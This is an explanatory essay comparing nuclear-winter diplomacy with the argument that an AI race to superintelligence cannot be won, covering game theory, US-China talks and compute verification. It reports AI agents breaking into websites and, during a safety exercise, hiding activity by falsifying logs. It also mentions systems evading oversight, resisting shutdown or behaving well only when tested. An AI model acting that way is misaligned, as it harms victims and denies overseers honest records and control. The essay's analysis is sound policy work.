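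The sentence may have been more useful in 2022. That November, as worry grew that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, Moscow publicly reaffirmed the January statement. Twelve days later Biden and Xi met in Bali and, according to the American account, repeated the sentence and said they opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. China's support mattered to Russia, so a shared text Xi had already endorsed gave Washington an easy way to ask for his help. The Chinese account left out the sentence and the reference to nuclear threats. Russia also had other reasons for restraint, including the limited military value of a nuclear strike and the risk of war with NATO. The case for the statement's influence would be much stronger with evidence that Russian leaders discussed it, or China's view of it, when they considered their options.

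## The same argument about AI, and how governments have answered it

On 19 November 2026, two days before the 41st anniversary of the Geneva statement, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, none about AI. Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen but issued no similar sentence about it. Some writers on AI argue that a race to superintelligence cannot be won either.

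### The argument in four premises

1. States are racing to build superintelligence, because each expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system reliably.
3. Haste makes failure more likely, because time spent on testing and safety research is time lost in the race.
4. A system that escaped human control would harm every state, including the one that built it.

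If all of this is true, a state that comes first without having solved alignment wins nothing. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, distinguished an arms race from a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it.

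Few people claim that developers have solved alignment. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about winning the AI race, but even it acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. These agents were far less capable than a superintelligence would be, though the damage they did was not close to catastrophic.

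The claim that a failure would harm every state is easier to dispute. If engineers could contain an escaped system within one company or country, the winner would take a serious risk but might still come out ahead. The argument also depends on alignment staying unsolved. A state that solved it in time could win in the ordinary sense, so supporters of the race can argue that a government should fund safety research and keep racing, much as the hawks looked to better technology in response to nuclear winter. But partial progress on alignment could persuade a government that the race had become safe enough to win, much as Sagan feared that cleaner weapons would make a first strike more tempting.

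Another reply is that the leading country has time to be careful. A country two years ahead could spend a year on safety and still finish first, but a one-month lead would be too short for that. The leader would also have to know how large its lead was and be willing to give up some of it when it seemed closest to winning.

### Why a frightened state might race anyway

A government could accept all four premises and still not stop. Suppose that a state gains 10 by winning the race and loses 5 by coming second, in arbitrary units. If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, every state also loses 60. A state with no competitor can take its time and has a 10 percent chance of losing control. In a close race the chance is 30 percent.

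1. If the rival stops, carrying on alone is worth 10 − (0.1 × 60), or 4. Stopping as well is worth 0, so the state carries on.
2. If the rival races at full speed regardless, stopping costs 5 + (0.3 × 60), or 23. Racing with an even chance of winning costs only 15.5, so the state races.
3. If the harm from losing control is 600 instead of 60, carrying on alone costs 50, and the state would rather stop if its rival does. But if the rival races regardless, stopping costs 185 and racing costs 177.5, so it still races.

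Greater fear therefore makes a joint halt attractive, but it does not make a state stop alone while its rival continues. The earlier example of a nuclear crisis had a similar result.

The third calculation assumes that joining the race does not make the rival more careless. If it does, and the chance of losing control rises from 30 percent to above 31.25 percent, the state does better by stopping alone. People who want their own country to slow down first are in effect betting that its speed is a large part of why the other side hurries, while people who want to win are betting that the other side would hurry anyway.

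### Why nuclear winter is a closer parallel than mutual assured destruction

According to the no-winner argument about AI, the system a state builds would harm that state even if its rival switched off all of its own computers. This differs from mutual assured destruction, which depends on the enemy's retaliation. It is closer to Sagan's argument that a nuclear first strike would be self-defeating, because the resulting nuclear winter would harm the attacker even if the enemy never retaliated.

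The best-known proposal for restraint between states rests on deterrence instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to feel threatened by a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first by spying and covert interference, then by cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. Each state knows this and so avoids an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction".

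The inequality for a first strike, V > rR + sC, fits both arguments. Here V is the gain from building superintelligence first, r is the chance that rivals sabotage the attempt, R is the damage they do, s is the chance of losing control, and C is the harm from that. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the risk of sabotage, rR, to hold a state back, while Tegmark relies on the risk of losing control, sC.

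Deterrence by sabotage can work even on a government that thinks its engineers have everything under control, because that government still has to fear its rivals. But the rivals have to notice the project in time, judge correctly that it is a bid for dominance, and be able to stop it. Nuclear deterrence was easier, because a missile attack was hard to mistake for ordinary activity and thousands of warheads would have survived for retaliation. A large AI training run can look much the same whether the resulting model will be used to write software or plan a war. A state that fears it is about to miss its last chance to interfere also has a reason to strike early, which is the danger Schelling and Halperin described in 1961.

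Fear of losing control of AI can restrain a government without spying or military force, but only if the government feels that fear. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced by military strikes on illegal data centres if nothing else works. The threat of strikes adds a large penalty (rR) for any state that is not frightened by the risk of losing control (sC).

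Wang has since become chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies in the race. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an essay he published on 22 November 2026 about the risk of losing control. He wrote that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path".

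### AI as a slow disruption of many systems

In February 2024, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *Today's AI Threat*, an essay by Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack that compared AI with nuclear winter for a different reason. The essay responds to a one-sentence statement that hundreds of leading figures in AI signed in May 2023. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

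Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack thought that comparing AI to nuclear war encouraged people to imagine one sudden, total disaster. They traced this picture to the early Cold War and argued that it left out what researchers had since learned about nuclear dangers. Most of the harm from a nuclear winter would be indirect and uncertain, and often far from the war. They thought AI similarly disrupted many connected systems, and gave examples that were already happening: disinformation that spreads distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake media that make it harder to agree on what is real. They also warned that all-or-nothing thinking had driven some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race, and that people could repeat the mistake with AI.

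This version of the comparison gives little support to the no-winner argument. A country can lead the world in AI while distrust spreads, and may suffer less from that distrust than its rivals do, so there is no point at which coming first becomes ruinous. The disagreement resembles the one between Sagan, who saw a threshold, and Thompson and Schneider, who did not. If AI does most of its harm gradually, governments have reason to take many limited measures, such as testing models and reporting accidents. A halt makes more sense if the main danger is a single system causing harm that nobody can recover from. The hacking by OpenAI's agents fits neither case neatly, because the agents went beyond what their developers intended, but the harm was limited and the company could respond.

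### The call to slow down and Washington's reply

American policy in 2025 treated AI as a race that somebody would win. The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, begins by describing a contest for global dominance. It recommends removing regulations, building data centres faster, exporting American technology and tightening controls on advanced chips. It also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, so it acknowledges the technical problem but treats it as something to work on during the race.

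The strongest challenge to this approach came from people at the companies competing to develop AI. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed his position, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported a more controlled pace, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). A few days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly.

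Trump rejected the idea the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" on the technology, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that he also claimed winning would help to address the risks. This is the argument that the country in the lead has room to be careful. It works only if that country intends to give up some of its lead for safety, and a president who thinks the dangers will not happen has little reason to do so. In the inequality, Trump was setting s close to zero, as many war planners did with nuclear winter.

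David Sacks, who designed the administration's light approach to AI regulation, told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, a Greek report that draws on the Washington Post. He also doubted that their motives were entirely unselfish, and pointed out that they might be legally liable if their products caused a serious cyberattack.

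Sacks was right that any company can train its next model more slowly without asking Washington, and that a slowdown could protect the leading companies from newer competitors. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that does not, and companies that agree on a pace may break antitrust laws against collusion. Amodei and other executives had therefore asked for an exemption so that they could coordinate on safety, and Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least facilitate the discussions. Their problem is a smaller version of the one between states, except that companies in one country have a government above them that could settle it.

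The government chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These checks may make each company more careful, but they do not limit how fast the companies move as a group, so they do not end the race.

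### China's position

Xi has spoken more often than Trump about keeping AI under control. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he called AI's opportunities and risks unprecedented and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. China's official AI safety framework, updated that September, lists loss of human control among the risks. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Shenzhen that November, he told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the English wording of Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

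These remarks are closer to the no-winner argument than anything Trump has said, but still far from it. Xi asked for coordination, not slower development, and he did not suggest that coming first would be worthless. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the Chinese government wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Spreading AI through the economy is different from racing to superintelligence, and some Western analysts think China cares more about using AI than about being the first to surpass human abilities. If they are right, the US government may be hurrying to beat a rival with a somewhat different goal. But China is also trying to build its own advanced chips, which it would need for either purpose.

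Xi's calls for cooperation also suit China because it is behind in AI. Shared rules could constrain the United States more, just as Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons would have favoured Moscow. A self-interested proposal can still be sincere and could still reduce the danger. But Americans have a reason to discount Xi's calls, as their predecessors did with Soviet warnings about nuclear winter.

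### What came of the dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president, but no regular talks followed. The two governments first discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round of talks was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

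Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement kept "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the dialogue is not necessarily about systems that exceed humans at nearly every task.

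The incident channel was the most practical part of the agreement. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why it could help. If American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, neither government has a clear way to assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. The two sides will have to define an incident, which might be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and decide who answers at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, judges an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. If so, the belief that America is winning makes modest agreements easier to reach but also makes a larger one seem unnecessary.

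Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

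Ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The agreement goes further than a statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

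However, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, as VOA points out. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes. Reports of the summit do not mention a separate round of the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange due in November. Trump told NBC only that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

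Even a written version would leave much unresolved. It would have to define a "major" operation, and a human can be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The US and China kept competing over AI during the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to be careful". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports Xi's call for human control alongside Trump's vow in the same city to oppose any "globalist regulation". Bessent saw no contradiction between the talks and the competition, arguing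 that the rule about military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

His position is reasonable if the main dangers are careless generals and misread accidents, because rivals can agree to avoid those and go on competing. It does not answer the no-winner argument, in which the competition itself causes the danger. The incident channel is more like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed in 1987, than the sentence they agreed to in 1985. The AI dialogue was at least scheduled for a particular month, but Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen has no date, venue or agenda.

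### Which links have a counterpart

| Link in the 1980s account | Counterpart for AI | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke would chill the continents | A system beyond human control would harm every state | Plausible, with much disagreement about how likely it is |
| A first strike would ruin the attacker | Coming first would ruin the winner | Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares have made the case in public |
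| The leaders believed it | American and Chinese leaders accept that nobody can win | Missing for Trump, and at most partial for Xi |
| The leaders said so jointly | A joint statement that nobody can win the race | Missing |
| The two states changed course | Both states slow down or accept limits | Missing, apart from an incident channel without agreed details |

Governments have signed a weaker statement. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China and more than twenty other countries recognised that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that problems of control were one possible cause. This resembles the reference to "catastrophic consequences" in the second sentence of the Geneva security paragraph. But the declaration has no equivalent of "cannot be won", and its signatories have kept competing.

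Some of the people who spread the nuclear argument have counterparts in AI. Since 2023, Western and Chinese scientists have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed "red lines", including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Velikhov had direct access to Gorbachev, but nobody has shown that a scientist with these views has similar access to Xi or Trump.

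There is also some public pressure over AI. Such pressure explains Reagan's words in 1982 better than climate science does. Barack Obama urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue in 2026, and the Republicans lost control of Congress that November, though a war with Iran and expensive fuel are other possible explanations. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has since called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The pressure has not changed Trump's language much so far. In both September and November, he accepted the idea of guardrails but rejected limits on development.

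The two cases differ most in what the leaders believe beforehand. In Geneva, both sides already thought that nobody could win a nuclear war, so their statement did not depend on a new theory. American and Chinese leaders have no comparable long-held belief about AI, so the no-winner argument alone would have to persuade them, and Trump would have to take back his public statements about winning.

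## Where the comparison between nuclear winter and AI fails

Trump and Xi would need very persuasive evidence to give up on winning the AI race, and the evidence about AI is less solid than the evidence Sagan had about nuclear winter in 1983.

### No agreed model of losing control

The TTAPS group started from measurable quantities, such as how much light a gram of soot absorbs. Researchers in Moscow could put the same figures into their own computer, and critics could name the figure they doubted, as Teller did with the amount of soot that rain would remove. Nobody has a comparable calculation for loss of control of AI. People often disagree about whether a superintelligence would have aims of its own, or whether its developers would notice a problem in time to fix it. No laboratory measurement can settle either question today.

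Researchers mostly have to rely on opinion surveys to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theory paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses a figure of 15 percent for the risk of catastrophe in a race. It cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. Typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent, while in earlier surveys, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 percent.

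These figures describe different outcomes, and even the experts' figures are guesses, but differences this large matter. If winning brings a gain of 10 and disaster a loss of 60, as in the earlier examples, the break-even chance of losing control is about 17 percent. An adviser who believes the chance is 5 percent would carry on, while one who believes it is 30 percent would stop, and neither could prove the other wrong.

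Nuclear winter was uncertain too, and a leader can take a danger seriously without an exact figure. But researchers know how to narrow the range of smoke estimates. They need to measure large fires better and have several groups model the same cases. With AI, they would first have to agree on the cases. Tests on today's systems help a little, as forest fires did for smoke, but a much more capable system might behave well in a test because it recognised that it was being tested.

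### What could play the part of TTAPS

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, is the closest thing to an official scientific account of AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report covers systems that might evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts think current systems may show early signs of these behaviours, but they differ widely on how likely loss of control is. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) notes in *International AI safety report 2026*.

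This makes it more like the SCOPE review of the 1980s than like TTAPS. The experts collected many people's findings, whereas Sagan's group had one striking result that others could check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its research priorities, which suggests that much of this work remains to be done. Chinese and Western scientists have jointly proposed red lines, but a statement of concern contains no calculations for a sceptic to check.

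A real counterpart to TTAPS might be an experiment in which American and Chinese laboratories both found that AI systems trained in ordinary ways resisted correction more often as they became more capable. Governments would then have a measured trend to debate. Chinese researchers could run the experiment on Chinese models, which would make it a better check than the Soviet study of nuclear winter, which relied on an American climate model and American smoke estimates. Researchers would still have to extrapolate the trend to systems that nobody has built, and sceptics would attack that step.

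### The 2026 break-ins as warnings

Smaller AI failures happen in public and provide a kind of evidence that was never available for nuclear winter. In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

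During a safety exercise, the agents entered a system without permission and tried to hide what they had done. This looks like a small-scale preview of loss of control, but a more reassuring reading is that the developers had isolated the test environment poorly. Engineers can isolate it better and change the training.

Both readings fit the facts. They differ on whether people could still correct similar behaviour in far more capable systems, and an incident that people managed to stop cannot settle that.

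A visible accident can still influence a leader more than a forecast does. Chernobyl changed Gorbachev's thinking more clearly than any climate study did, but it also did far more damage than the Hugging Face break-in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September 2001 attacks as evidence that large shocks can produce fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. An AI accident on that scale might have the same effect if people could recover from it.

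Governments also have to hear about accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. Hugging Face and the Australian government were outside victims and could report what happened to them, but if an incident stayed inside a company's own network, there might be no one outside the company to report it.

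### Two states that agree on the danger and race anyway

In the inequality for a first strike, V > rR + sC, the gain V had to outweigh the expected harm from retaliation and a ruined climate. In 1985 V was small or doubtful, because the attacker would have won power over a devastated enemy. AI yields gains throughout its development, because companies sell each new model and armies and laboratories use it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can replace people in most mental work.

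Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a large C, the harm from losing control, may have no effect on whether a state races. If one state or the other is certain to deploy the technology, a state that holds back suffers the same disaster when its rival's system escapes. In a simplified version of his calculation, winning is worth 10, coming second is worth nothing, and both states agree on the size of C.

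| What each state believes | Finishing first | Letting the rival finish first | Advantage of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a 30% chance of losing control, C = 60 | −8 | −18 | 10 |
| Both have a 30% chance, C = 600 | −170 | −180 | 10 |
| Own chance 20%, rival's 30%, C = 60 | −2 | −18 | 16 |
| Own chance 20%, rival's 30%, C = 600 | −110 | −180 | 70 |

Every outcome is negative, so both states would be better off if nobody built the system, yet each still wants to finish first. When the chance of disaster is the same whoever wins, the advantage of finishing first is 10 however terrible the disaster would be, because the expected loss is the same either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. When each state believes its own engineers are more careful, though at most one can be right, a worse disaster makes racing more attractive because each wants to keep the other from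 building the system.

For this reason, Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious AI disaster that people survive, to achieve little by itself. It would raise everyone's estimate of C, which makes no difference when the chances are equal and speeds up the race between two states that each feel safer than the other. He thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the rewards and penalties.

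Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which waiting meant survival. The contrast is less sharp for nuclear winter. If Moscow had been certain that an American attack was coming, holding back its own missiles would not have saved it from the smoke, so much of C would have cancelled there too. The threat of nuclear winter could deter a first strike because each side had good reason to think the other might never launch one. For AI, Tan assumes instead that the rival will go ahead whatever happens.

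Models without that assumption give more hopeful results. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose their speed at the same time. If the harm they fear exceeds the advantage of being first, they may still speed up, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause as they watch each other. A disaster can happen only while the leading system is ahead of safety research, and it ends both companies' profits. Both companies race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can happen, and at high risk only restraint is stable.

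Suppose, in this model, that both companies' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI could. If the companies keep level with safety research, they give up half of that growth, or 10 percentage points a year. Restraint is then worth more to both of them than racing if racing brings a risk of disaster of more than about 10 percent a year. If safety research moved three quarters as fast, a risk of 5 percent would be enough.

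Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a company that pauses can rely to some extent on its rival's wish to avoid disaster, so pausing does not amount to surrender. But if companies can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because one can build a lead before the other responds.

A promise to be careful whatever the other side does tends to fail. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who always takes the safe option loses to one who takes a single risk, gets half a step ahead and then plays safe. At the highest risk in the study, the only stable strategy is to begin safely and take risks only if the other player does. But in this game some of the danger falls only on the winner, so deliberately staying behind can be safer.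 Staying behind would not protect the loser of a real race if the winner's superintelligence escaped.

Mathematics cannot show which of these games the United States and China are playing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, even if both expect ruin. When the gap is wider, a cautious leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both countries might race, or the United States might pause while China races.

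### The missing stalemate

By 1985 neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's forces and escape retaliation, so the statement that nobody could win described the existing situation. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy research organisation, argues that AI changes the situation "from a stalemate into a sprint", in which the winner would gain lasting supremacy and the loser could not hit back. Like Tan, the essay uses the term "suicide region" for a period in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. No normal company would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but a state might if it thought the alternative was certain defeat.

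AI does lack an equivalent of the missile submarine, which could survive an attack and so let its owner wait. But the conclusion depends on the winner taking almost everything. Tan's model shows how much this matters. A state rushes to deploy AI once its value passes I / ((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deploying it, π is the chance that it is safe and S is the loser's share of the gains. Suppose that I is 10 and π is 0.5:

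- If the loser gets nothing, the state rushes once AI is worth 20.
- If the loser gets a quarter, the figure is 40.
- If the loser gets 40 percent, it is 100.
- If the two sides share equally, no value is high enough to make rushing worthwhile.

A country that came second in AI would probably still have its nuclear weapons, and the nuclear stalemate would survive unless the winner's AI could quickly find submarines and disable missiles. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not turn that lead into lasting control over the Soviet Union. A superintelligence might give a country the decisive advantage that early nuclear bombers did not. Nobody knows whether it would, but a government that believes so will act as though the stalemate has already ended.

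Governments could also try to create a stalemate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) borrow from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want to make AI infrastructure and the systems around it more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less decisive and less tempting to fight over. If this worked, a state could safely wait, as it can with missile submarines, but the strategy would help less against an AI system that nobody controlled.

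Mutual sabotage is a more worrying possibility. In the simplest game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, both sides would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, which give both sides a reason to fear the technology as well as each other.

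### One launch order and many business decisions

Sagan wanted to prevent a single act that a few people could order and everyone would recognise. AI development has no equivalent act. A company trains a model, sells it, and uses the income and often the model itself to build the next one. None of these steps looks like starting a war, and nobody knows in advance at which step the risk would become too great.

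A company also has less to lose from an AI disaster than society does. Suppose a company is worth 100, and releasing its next model would add 2 to that value but carry a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing society 10,000. The company can lose no more than the 100 it is worth, so it stands to gain 2 against an expected loss of 1. Society's expected loss is 100. The company's managers may care about the harm to others, but if they hold the model back, they risk losing customers to competitors who care less.

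Tan suggests requiring developers to deposit money before releasing a powerful system and to forfeit it if they have no independent safety certificate. To remove the incentive to rush, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each side. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still encourage caution and could work reasonably well for survivable accidents.

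In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The American government's centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, less than a top laboratory may pay one senior researcher. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. A political committee that opposes AI rules has raised more than $125 million. Ferguson calls for a new détente based on AI arms control, and expects that easing the competition between the superpowers would relieve some of the pressure on American companies.

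Reagan and Gorbachev commanded the forces that their statement was about. An American president who agreed with Xi to slow down AI would have to impose the agreement on private companies with investors, customers and lobbyists. Xi has more control over Chinese companies, which could make Americans wonder whether he was enforcing the limits as strictly as he claimed.

Gradual development has an advantage, though, because people can stop partway, which they can't do with a missile attack. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that pauses keeps what it has built and can start again at any time, so a mistaken pause is much easier to correct than a mistaken launch. But if existing systems are already ahead of safety research, they remain risky during a pause until the research catches up.

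### Counting missiles and checking computers

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the other side destroy its missiles, which are large and have one purpose. A limit on AI training would be harder to verify, because AI chips are small and the same chip can analyse medical scans or help to train a dangerous system. Inspectors would have to count the chips and also find out what programs they were running. In this respect, the limit is more like the treaty against aiming at cities, which Sagan rejected because nobody could check it.

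*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends counting chips by tracking them from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. If governments let them in, inspectors could begin almost immediately by counting the chips in known data centres and installing cameras. A treaty could then ban any training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computing.

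A country could try to get around such a limit by splitting one run among many sites. If the run needed 100,000 chips, twenty sites with 5,000 each could share the work, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If the computing needed to get the same result halved every year, a limit set in 2026 would have to fall to an eighth of its original level by 2029 to stop the same system. START did not have this problem, because the destructive power of a warhead did not double every year.

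Small violations would also matter more under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. When each side has 6,000 warheads, hiding another 50 adds less than 1 percent to an arsenal, but one hidden training run might produce the system that the treaty was meant to prevent.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence for checking what the chips are doing. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A cheating country would have to evade all six at once. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but people can lie, and a government may trust everyone involved in a secret project to keep quiet. The group expects countries to be able to get around the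 technical methods until much more research is done. Its plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

More recent work has filled in parts of this plan. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that taps a data centre's network and records the traffic for both sides to check. The device would not find undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to track chips and enforce limits on computing, but it leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, so someone still has to work out whether a country could use those to cheat.

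Even perfect monitoring might not keep both sides calm. Tan argues that a state can relax while it sees its rival is years from success, but may rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own if it sees the rival is about to finish. He therefore wants verification to come with a guarantee that the loser will share in the gains.

These problems may be easier to solve than they look if governments want to solve them. In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site before the Politburo had approved the project. Baker and colleagues suggest starting in similarly modest ways, such as with voluntary trials with companies and exercises in which experts try to cheat the system. Scher and Thiergart favour a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing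 chips. Most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research.

### Differences that favour restraint

Some differences make an agreement on AI easier. In 1985 the superpowers had about 22,000 strategic warheads between them, and arms control meant destroying weapons that their armed forces had planned around for decades. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so governments could agree not to build one and still keep every AI system they already have.

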